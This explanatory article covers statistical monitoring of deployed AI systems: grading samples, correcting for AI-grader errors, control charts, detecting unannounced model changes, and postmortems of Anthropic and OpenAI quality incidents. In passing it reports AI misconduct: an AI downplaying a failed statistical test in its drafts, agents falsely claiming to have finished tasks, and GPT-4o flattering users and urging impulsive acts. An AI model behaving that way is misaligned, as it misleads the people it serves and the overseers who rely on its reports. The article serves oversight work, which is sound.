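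One of Zhu's cases shows how such evidence can help a person reject a flawed study. The AI proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural people with city dwellers. This method works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test run by the fixed code showed that they weren't. The AI played the problem down in its early drafts, but the test result stayed on the record through several rounds of review, and the researcher in charge refused to approve the study for publication.

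A reviewer of customer replies needs to see the order record and the current policy next to the draft. Without them, the reviewer can judge only how well the reply reads, which doesn't reveal whether the refund amount is wrong. An error that someone has deliberately disguised would be even harder to catch.

The same case depended on the researcher having real authority to refuse. The evidence for this condition is thin, because none of these experiments compared reviewers who could refuse freely with reviewers who could not. But if a reviewer has a quota of 60 drafts an hour and must spend ten minutes rewriting each draft they reject, every rejection puts them ten drafts behind. That discourages them from rejecting drafts, even if their job description allows it. With 10,000 drafts a day, the company in the example could give reviewers the time, records and freedom to refuse for only a small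 fraction of them.

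## How is an AI system's error rate measured and charted?

The company in the example can properly check 200 drafts a day, but not 10,000. Grading 200 at five minutes each, with the order record and current policy open beside the draft, takes about 17 hours, or a day's work for two people. Process control depends on their grades, or those of an AI model in their place. The company has to define a defect, draw the sample, grade it, plot the result against limits, and decide in advance how to respond to an alarm.

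Factories have been measuring and charting error rates for a century, while AI companies have very little practice at it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes best practice as "nascent". Its open questions include how often to monitor and how to balance automated monitoring with human checks.

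### Defining a defect and drawing the sample

A usable standard for the customer replies might define a reply as defective if it gives an amount, date or entitlement that conflicts with the order record or the policy in force that day, promises something the policy forbids, or omits a step the customer has to take. Reviewers would rate tone on a separate scale and count each defective reply once, however many errors it contains.

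The standard includes a clause about omissions because graders tend to overlook them. It should also specify whether a right answer reached the wrong way is a defect. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a benchmark's grader accepted 587 runs by AI agents doing clinical tasks. Of these, a rule-based checker found nine in which the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. Similarly, an assistant that states the right refund without opening the customer's order will probably be wrong next time.

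Before using the standard, the company should have two people apply it separately to the same replies, and should rewrite the standard where they disagree. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) puts this check of the measurement before any charting.

The sample has to be random and come from all the drafts, not just those that drew complaints or that a checking model flagged. The company should also save each draft before staff correct it, or the measured error rate will reflect the staff's corrections as well as the assistant's work.

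When requests differ in difficulty, sampling each type separately helps. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) used an AI pipeline that extracts 28 categories of social information from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories.

Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 replies are about deliveries, with 1% defective, 1,500 are about refunds, with 6% defective, and 500 are about complaints, also with 6% defective. That makes the usual 200 defects. If the refund rate doubles to 12%, the overall rate rises only to 2.9%, and a chart of the overall rate takes about two weeks on average to raise an alarm. A separate chart based on 60 refund replies a day takes five or six days. If the company samples refunds more heavily, it must weight the results by each type's share of the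 traffic to calculate an overall rate. The rest of the example uses a plain random sample of 200.

### What grader errors do to the rate

Graders make mistakes in both directions. Statisticians call the detection rate *sensitivity*, and the share of sound outputs that a grader correctly passes *specificity*, so the false rejection rate is one minus the specificity. If p is the true defect rate, the grader will on average report:

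observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If 2% of replies are defective, a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% correctly flags 1.6% of all replies (0.02 × 0.80) and wrongly flags another 2.9% (0.98 × 0.03). It reports a defect rate of about 4.5%, more than double the true rate. About two thirds of its flags are false, even though it wrongly flags only 3% of sound replies, because there are 49 sound replies for every defective one.

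This grader's misses and false flags cancel out when the assistant's true defect rate is about 13%. The grader overstates the defect rate when the true rate is lower than that and understates it when the true rate is higher.

Rearranging the equation gives a correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected error rate here is (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 ÷ 0.77, or 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to AI graders. They estimate the grader's two error rates from a calibration set (outputs that people have also graded) and widen the confidence interval to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. In their simulations, 95% intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while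 the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

When defects are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the true specificity is 97%, the company would get a corrected rate of 3.3% by assuming 98%, and 0.7% by assuming 96%. Estimating the specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 replies that people have checked and found sound. Daily figures are too noisy to correct one at a time. On about one day in five, the grader would flag six or fewer of the 200 replies, and the corrected rate would be zero or negative.

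*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. Its AI judge decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, so the figures in the example are realistic. But those estimates come from only 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs, and the correction assumes that they hold across all 65,704 pairs in the study.

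A company that only wants to know whether the error rate has changed can skip the correction and chart the grader's raw flags against the grader's own baseline, since a steady rate of false flags raises both. The false flags still add noise, so a change takes longer to detect, as the worked chart below shows.

### How good are AI models as graders?

AI graders are usually judged by how often they agree with people, but this measure is close to useless for rare defects. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader agreed with human raters on 88% of answers to legal questions. It caught 97% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were correct but vague. Those false rejections were tolerable because 28% of the answers were wrong. If only 2% of customer replies were defective, a grader with the same error rates would flag nearly 17% of them.

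AI graders are worst at noticing when something is missing. The best configurations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) caught between 25% and 37% of the omissions that researchers had planted in clinical notes. Physicians did about as badly in an earlier study, where they reviewed notes without the source document, so the task itself may be part of the problem. On real notes from commercial vendors, detections and false alarms both rose steeply, so error rates measured on a benchmark are not a reliable guide for the company.

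A confident tone may also mislead AI judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for "false successes", in which an agent reports finishing a task it has not finished. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the strongest AI judge flagged 10% of all runs and found 13% of the false successes, compared with the 10% that flagging at random would have found. A small conventional classifier that used structural features of the run found 72%. The judge was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a capable model that newer ones have surpassed.

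Combining different methods can catch more faults. In the clinical study with planted faults, a majority vote of AI judges caught 87% and a rule-based checker caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults, yet accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The company could use ordinary code to compare every refund amount with the order database and use the AI grader to judge promises and explanations.

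The way a model grades can matter more than which model does the grading. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes oral-style exams that an AI held by chat and graded turn by turn. When the researchers had a different model, Claude Fable 5, grade the finished transcripts, it agreed with the original grades only about a third of the time. They then had GPT-5.2, which had produced the original grades, grade the finished transcripts, and it disagreed with those grades just as often. The two human authors also disagreed with each other, because one graded leniently and the other strictly. So the company has to keep the grading procedure constant, along with the standard, and start a new chart whenever the procedure changes.

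A grader's error rates also depend on whose work it grades. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, found that an AI judge's scores fell within the range of disagreement among human reviewers. But when scoring whether the result was correct, the judge's correlation with the reviewers was 0.76 on answers written by people and 0.62 on answers written by AI.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. Fiedler summarises a grader by J, which is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. The grader in the customer example has a J of 0.77. On biology questions, the model Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it graded one AI model's answers and 0.09 when it graded another's. Dividing by a J this small magnifies every mistake in the calibration. In one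 of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing the grader's error rates from one model's answers for the other's led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

Lee and colleagues and Fiedler differ in emphasis on how far to trust the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues prefer it because it remains valid when the defect rate changes, as long as the grader's own error rates stay the same, whereas several rival methods assume a constant defect rate. This is an advantage for monitoring, which is meant to detect such changes. But a fault in the pipeline usually brings a new kind of error, and nobody has measured how well the grader catches that kind. The same doubt applies when the supplier introduces a new model, so the company should have people label some of the new model's replies before relying on old calibration figures.

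One safeguard is a fixed set of replies that people have already graded. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends choosing a set that represents all the material, including borderline cases, never altering it, and having the AI grade it again whenever something changes. If the AI's verdicts on these replies shift, the grader has changed. Without this check, the company could easily mistake a change in the grader for a rise in defects, because a fall in the grader's specificity from 97% to 95.5% has the same effect on the chart as a doubling of the true defect rate.

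To estimate the level of errors, the company does better to have its two people grade the 200 replies than to rely on an AI grader. Lee and colleagues worked out when an AI grader with unlimited outputs to grade, corrected with a given number of human labels, gives a more precise estimate than those labels alone. None of the seven AI judges they examined did so on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, although stronger models came closer and one judge succeeded on an easier benchmark. Improving on human labels is hardest when defects are rare. By their formula, at a 2% defect rate, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need more than 98% of each. An AI grader is more useful for spotting a change quickly, since it can grade thousands of replies a day.

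### When acting on an output changes the outcome

Outcomes such as customer complaints are an imperfect substitute for grading the assistant's output, because they also depend on how staff act on that output.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes how acting on an algorithm's predictions can distort its measured accuracy. Its example is an algorithm that predicts which hospital patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for the patients it rates as high-risk. If the appointments work, fewer of those patients come back, so correct high-risk ratings look like errors. The patients sent home without follow-up are mostly at low risk, which makes the algorithm's low-risk ratings look more accurate than they are. These distortions grow as doctors place more trust in a good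 algorithm.

The study simulated a sudden change in patients' risk under twelve sets of conditions and compared a naive chart, which ignores this effect, with six that allow for it. The naive chart detected the change fastest when risk changed for the whole population, partly because the apparent accuracy of the high-risk warnings had already dropped when the algorithm came into use. In other conditions it was among the slowest. The best of the adjusted charts checked whether the predicted risks were overconfident for any group of patients. Assigning follow-up at random, which removes the bias at its source, sped up detection only in some conditions.

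These are simulations of one invented case, so the ranking may not carry over to other systems, but the bias itself is easy to reproduce. If a checking model flags doubtful drafts and staff correct them before sending, those customers have nothing to complain about, and anyone who compares flags with complaints will conclude that the checker raises false alarms. Grading the original drafts avoids this. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, list other ways records can be misleading. Doctors may consult an algorithm only for difficult cases, or be more likely to record nausea after surgery if the algorithm predicted it.

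### The proportion chart

With a graded sample each day, the company can draw a proportion chart, or p-chart, which plots the share of the sample that is defective. Assume for now that the graders make no mistakes. The centre line is the baseline rate of 2%, and the upper limit is three standard deviations above it:

2% + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 200) = about 4.97%

In a sample of 200 replies, the upper limit is 9.94 defective replies, so ten or more trigger an alarm. The lower limit would be below zero, so a low count can't trigger one, whether the system has improved or the grader has stopped finding defects.

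Engineers describe a chart's performance by its average run length, the mean number of samples it takes to raise an alarm. While the true rate stays at 2%, each day has about a 0.75% chance of ten or more defects, so a false alarm occurs about every 134 days. The textbook figure for three-sigma limits, one false alarm in 370 samples, assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but counts of rare defects have a long upper tail. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise setting limits from the actual distribution in such cases, and choosing the false alarm rate by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a missed one.

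Now suppose the returns policy changes, an old page stays in the search index, and the defect rate doubles to 4%. The sample will contain eight defects on average, which is still under the limit. The chance of an alarm is about 28% each day, so the wait for one averages 3.6 days and is longer than a week one time in ten. Over the average wait, about 700 more defective replies go out than normal.

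The chart takes even longer to detect a change with the imperfect grader described earlier. When the true error rate doubles, the rate this grader reports rises only from 4.5% to 6.1%, while the upper limit calculated from its baseline is about 9%. The mean wait becomes 16 days, during which the system produces more than 3,000 extra defects. However, if the grader is an AI model, the company can have it grade 2,000 replies a day instead of 200, which lowers the limit to about 5.9% and cuts the mean wait to less than two days. A larger sample can make up for a mediocre grader in this way as long as the grader's error rates hold steady.

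All of these limits depend on the baseline error rate, which the company can only estimate from its own samples. Twenty days of grading give 4,000 replies, from which a true rate of 2% would usually be estimated at between about 1.6% and 2.4%. A company that estimated 1.6% would set its alarm at nine defects and have a false alarm about every 50 days. One that estimated 2.4% would set it at twelve and take nine days on average to notice a doubling of the error rate. Zwetsloot and colleagues write that charts generally need impractically large baseline samples to perform as the theory predicts. They also stress studying the baseline period before using it, because it may contain faults. The company should remove days with an identifiable fault, but not days that merely have many defects, since that would set the limits too tight.

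### The cumulative sum chart

The proportion chart treats each day separately, so three days with nine defects each raise no alarm, although together they are strong evidence of a change. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence forward. Each day's total is:

today's total = yesterday's total + today's defects − k, or zero if that is negative

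The company sets k, the reference value, halfway between the normal defect count and the smallest raised count it wants to detect quickly. The sample normally contains four defects on average, so if the company wants to detect a rise to six defects, or 3%, k is five. On a normal day the count is usually below five, so the total falls back towards zero. After a lasting increase, the total climbs, and it triggers an alarm when it reaches a second chosen number, here eight.

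| Day | Defects in sample | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 5 | 0 (not −2) |
| 2 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 + 7 − 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 + 9 − 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 + 6 − 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 + 8 − 5 | 10: alarm |

No day in this invented week has ten defects, so the proportion chart would not have signaled a problem. If negative totals were not reset to zero, a long run of good days would push the total so low that a new fault would take longer to detect.

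The next table compares the two charts for the customer replies, again assuming perfect graders and a sudden, lasting change.

| True defect rate | Extra defects a day | Mean wait, proportion chart | Mean wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0 | 134 days | about 180 days |
| 3% | 100 | 12.4 days | 7.8 days |
| 4% | 200 | 3.6 days | 3.3 days |
| 6% | 400 | 1.3 days | 1.7 days |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms than the proportion chart and still detects the small increase more than four days sooner. It has little advantage when the error rate doubles and is slightly slower when the rate triples. Detecting small increases matters because they can let through more defects than large ones. With the proportion chart, a rise to 3% lets about 1,240 extra defects through before the alarm, compared with about 520 for a rise to 6%, because the smaller rise goes unnoticed for much longer.

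The CUSUM's advantage is larger for measurements that follow a bell curve. According to a table from the statistics software company JMP, when the average moves by one standard deviation, an ordinary control chart takes an average of 44 samples to detect the change and a CUSUM takes about 10. Beyond about two and a half standard deviations, the ordinary chart detects the change about as quickly. Zwetsloot and colleagues support using both charts together, since the ordinary chart is also better at catching a fault that lasts a single day.

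Even a CUSUM takes a long time to detect a very small change. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses one to detect when a company that hosts AI models starts returning worse answers. It shows that the delay grows with the inverse square of the change, so a drop in accuracy half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

Machine-learning engineers often use the same method under the name Page–Hinkley test. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) ran it in a prototype on customer-support data from two brands, tracking how often a stored answer would have been correct for a new question. The test raised no false alarm for the brand whose rate stayed stable, and it needed only labels the system was already collecting.

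### Charting whether predicted risks are still right

A plain count weights every defect equally, even though some requests are harder than others. A product recall might fill a day with difficult questions and set off an alarm even though the assistant is working as well as usual. If a checking model estimates the probability that each reply is defective, the company can chart the accuracy of those probabilities over time.

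*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) develops a CUSUM for monitoring calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. For each new case, the method compares how likely the actual outcome was under the model's prediction with how likely it was under a specified alternative, such as odds twice as high. It then adds the logarithm of that ratio to the running total, in place of "today's defects minus k".

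If the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of a defect, a defective reply adds 0.67 to the total when the checker had given it a 2% chance of being defective, but only 0.51 when that chance was 20%. A sound reply subtracts 0.02 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. Unexpected errors therefore count for more, and a day of difficult questions need not raise an alarm if the checker rated the replies as more likely to be defective.

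Because the mix of cases varies, Franck and colleagues recalculate the alarm limit at every step. They simulate 5,000 sets of outcomes in which the predictions are correct, then set the limit so that the chance of a false alarm stays at one in 200 per step. In simulations with calibrated predictions, the average run length (the number of steps before an alarm) was between 205 and 234, close to the intended 200. When they doubled or halved the odds, or made the predictions too extreme or too cautious by a similar factor, the average run length fell to between 14 and 43.

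They then tried the method on a model that sorts photographs into vehicles and animals. They trained it without any pictures of aeroplanes or birds and showed it 8,000 familiar images, which raised no alarm. When they switched to aeroplanes and birds, the alarm came after 47 images. However, every image after the switch was of an unfamiliar kind. If only one request in 50 were new, as is more likely in customer service, far more would have to pass before an alarm. The method also requires the true outcome of each case soon afterwards, which for the customer replies means grading them.

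### Dependent outputs and repeated looking

The run lengths calculated for the customer replies assume that each reply fails independently, with the same probability every day. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed AI systems routinely break this assumption. Users write their next message in response to the last answer, many answers draw on the same retrieved documents, and tool results feed into later steps. Xie would therefore measure the whole interaction as one unit and ask whether the system's behaviour has changed, given what came before.

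Even a small departure from the assumption that errors are independent can make a chart unreliable. Suppose the defect rate is 1% on half of all days and 3% on the other half, because certain questions are more common on some days than others. The average is still 2%, and nothing has gone wrong, but the proportion chart now raises a false alarm about every 25 days instead of every 134. The company would soon ignore it. A good baseline study would reveal the pattern, because the daily counts would vary more than they should if errors were independent. The company could then widen the limits or chart each kind of question separately. It should sample and grade a conversation with several replies as one item, since one misunderstanding can cause errors in every reply.

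Checking the error rate repeatedly causes a different problem, because the chance of a false alarm accumulates. A 0.75% chance each day adds up to about 20% over a month and 94% over a year. Control charts allow for this, which is why engineers quote run lengths, but ordinary significance tests and confidence intervals do not. A manager who recalculates a 95% interval every morning and acts the first time it excludes 2% will be wrong far more often than 5% of the time. Watching several charts has a similar effect, and ten independent charts like this one would produce a false alarm about every two weeks.

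Xie recommends *anytime-valid* methods, whose guarantees hold no matter how often someone looks or when they stop. These methods usually give a wider interval for the same amount of data, so the alarm comes later. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) recovers some of that time by combining a few human labels with many from an AI model. In its experiments, this considerably shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate AI labels shortened it further.

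Xie's article is a short discussion piece with no experiments, so it doesn't show how badly ordinary charts perform on real AI systems. Its statistical point is still sound. A company that quotes a false alarm rate from a textbook formula should compare it with the rate it actually gets.

### Responding to an alarm

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend writing an action plan before the chart goes into use. In a factory, the plan may be to stop the line. A company usually can't stop answering its customers, so its plan has to cover who investigates, how soon, and what happens to replies in the meantime.

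The company should first check whether the alarm is real. If the defect rate doubles twice a year, more than half of all alarms on the proportion chart will be false. Someone should grade the flagged replies again and run the grader on its fixed set. If neither check finds a grading problem, the company can grade another 400 replies from the same day, which would take people about 33 hours. It should find about eight defects at the normal rate and about 16 at double that rate. Treating 12 or more as confirmation would confirm a little over 10% of false alarms and miss a little over 10% of real doublings.

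If the second sample confirms the change, the company looks for a cause in the pipeline, starting with anything that changed shortly before the alarm, including a model update that the supplier did not announce. It should keep the old limits during the search, because recalculating them from the bad days would make the higher error rate look normal and stop the alarms while the problem remained. New limits make sense once the company has found the cause and either removed it or knowingly accepted it.

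## What makes the error rate change, and how is the cause found?

A confirmed alarm on the customer-reply chart means the assistant has got worse, but the cause could be anywhere in the pipeline. The best evidence on how such causes arise, and how people trace them, comes from AI developers' published accounts of their own failures. These accounts are a skewed sample, because developers write about their own models and servers, and few people publish accounts of faults in a customer's documents and tools.

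### What changes in an AI pipeline

The supplier may update the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025, when a new version of GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. Changing the model's instructions can also make its output worse. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request) telling the model to keep most final responses under about 100 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this line and other prompt changes together made the agent write worse code.

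Sometimes an insider changes the instructions without approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. At the time, two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

A model can also give worse answers when only the software or chips that run it have changed. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation of OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The team found slightly worse performance on some older hardware, and a software bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

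The model may do its job correctly but work from stale retrieved documents, such as the old returns page in the customer example. tianpan.co's *The AI On-Call Playbook* (2026), a practitioner's guide, adds that the software that assembles the model's input may silently cut important information. Both faults look like the model's mistakes, and the company can tell the difference only if it saves the model's input with each draft.

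Finally, users may start asking for different things. The Codex team found that people were connecting more outside tools to the agent over time. More sessions were also running long enough to need "compaction", in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. The team's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. A gradual shift like this is harder to trace than a bad update because it has no recorded date.

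### Checking whether the supplier changed the model

A company that rents a model usually can't inspect it, and the supplier may not announce every change. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to check for changes from outside.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and then choosing one. Some suppliers will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because other users' requests share the same computation and successive requests may go to different chips. The test therefore compares averages:

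1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, with the log-probabilities of the leading candidates.
2. Repeat this several times to get one set of readings, and collect a second set later.
3. For each candidate token, find the difference between its average log-probability in the two sets. If it averaged −1.2 before and −1.5 after, the difference is 0.3. Average these differences across all the tokens.
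4. Shuffle the readings between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation. If the shuffled sets rarely differ as much as the real ones did, something has probably changed.

A one-letter prompt is enough because most changes to a model, such as further training, alter weights throughout the network and so affect its response to almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small models. It detected changes as small as one step of further training on one example, but was less reliable at detecting changes from a lightweight training method that alters the weights far less. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly giving the model an algebra test.

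They then checked 189 commercial endpoints (access points to hosted models) from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24. They flagged a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run.

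Companies that host open-weight models had most of the suspected changes, even though the published weights of these models are fixed. This is partly because they ran about four fifths of the endpoints, but they also had a higher rate, at about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined. The lower figure is based on only three changes, so the gap is uncertain.

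No supplier confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new serving software, or a harmful change from a harmless one. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides up text.

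For the company with the customer replies, an alarm from this test is a reason to grade more replies that day. The supplier could still have a fault when there is no alarm, because a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would show up in an hourly check only about once every five days, too rarely to change the average much. The test also works only where the supplier returns log-probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on the model marketplace OpenRouter returned them.

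*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that avoids that last restriction. The tester looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to be the model's top choice. With the model's randomness setting at its minimum, a tiny change in the model can switch which token it picks, and the tester can see this from the replies alone.

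The company should also record the model name returned with each reply. A user in the OpenAI community forum thread *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* cites that name as evidence that a smaller model was answering requests meant for GPT-5.6.

### Tracing the cause step by step

Suppose the defect rate in customer replies has doubled to 4%, and the company has confirmed the alarm with a second sample. It now has 600 graded replies from the same day, about 24 of them defective. The company next splits all 600 by model version, the server or route that handled them, and type of request.

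If the old returns page is causing 200 extra defects a day, all in refund replies, splitting the sample by request type will show it. About 17 of the 90 refund replies will be defective, compared with about five normally. The other 510 replies will contain about seven defects, as usual. But trying many splits raises the chance of a false alarm, so the company should check any suspicious group with a fresh sample.

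It then checks its change log, a dated record of every alteration to the model, instructions, documents, tools and software, for changes made around the time the increase began. The increase began before the alarm, and on a CUSUM chart its start is roughly just after the last day the running total was zero. In the invented week in the previous section, the alarm came on day 7 but the total was last zero on day 3, so the search should start around day 4.

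tianpan.co recommends checking infrastructure changes from the last 24 hours first, then shifts in the data, then prompt changes from the last 48 hours, and the model last. The order is sensible because the early checks are quick, but the time limits are too short for a sampled error rate. The company's proportion chart takes 3.6 days on average to detect a doubling, so the cause will usually be more than 24 hours old.

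A matching date is only a clue, because several things may have changed that day. To reproduce the fault, the company replays saved requests and changes one part of the pipeline at a time. Replaying 150 refund requests should produce about 29 defective replies with the old page in the search index and about nine without it. A single request would prove little, because the model's answers vary and most refund replies are sound even with the old page in the index.

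After deleting the page, the company has to check that the defect rate returns to 2%. One normal-looking daily sample isn't enough, because about one in ten would contain four or fewer defects even if the rate were still 4%. Over five days, the company should find about 20 defects if the fix worked and about 40 if it did nothing. It can also rerun the saved refund requests as a test whenever someone updates the index.

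### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Real investigations are messier, especially when several faults overlap. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these details:

| Fault | Start | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing software sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and up to 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing from 4 September |
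| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The model sometimes lost its most probable next token | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints spiked that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. The change was the most recent entry in the change log and explained the spike, but the underlying routing fault, by then 24 days old, was the more important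 one to fix.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations with bad answers. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the routing software tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

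Users' reports of specific symptoms helped engineers isolate the faults. The compiler bug was particularly hard to reproduce, because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the root cause. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4. Rolling back the code there too was a sensible precaution, but it left open whether the bug had ever affected that model.

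Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on live systems, and build better tools for investigating user feedback. It also added tests for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate calculation at the centre of the compiler bug with an exact one.

A daily random sample would not have found the routing fault quickly while it was small. Even if every misrouted request had produced a defect, a 2% defect rate would have risen only to 2.8%, and the company's proportion chart would have taken about 18 days to raise an alarm. Comparing each request with the type of server that handled it would have been much faster, because none of the misrouted requests should have gone to the long-input servers.

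### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI had a warning before it released the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although evaluations generally looked good and a trial with a small number of users seemed to show that they liked the new version. After its release, the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

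Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, as this kind of excessive agreement is called, but the company had no pre-release test for it. The company gave favourable numbers more weight than its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some responses more likely than others. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI made this early assessment a week after the release and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

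The user trial was a poor independent check because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just encouraged the model to earn better ratings. The customer-reply company would make the same mistake if it trained the assistant on customers' ratings and then used those ratings to judge it. An assistant that promised refunds too freely would then look excellent.

After releasing the update, OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act before it understood the cause because there was one obvious update to reverse. Anthropic had three overlapping faults, so it could not fix the problem by reversing a single update.

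OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a measurement. It also promised to announce subtle updates, which helps business customers because they can't log changes they don't know about.

### A comparable case in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic had another set of overlapping problems, this time in Claude Code rather than in the servers that run its models. On 4 March it lowered the agent's default reasoning effort because some users were waiting too long for answers. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added the length limit to the system prompt.

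Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and, as in 2025, initially struggled to distinguish them from normal variation. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time Anthropic published its findings in April, some users had cancelled their subscriptions and an executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

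The reasoning bug had passed several human and automated code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce inside Anthropic, one by suppressing the bug in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not find it.

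Engineers identified the harmful prompt line by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company reversed the change on 20 April. The line had passed several weeks of testing on a narrower set of evaluations.

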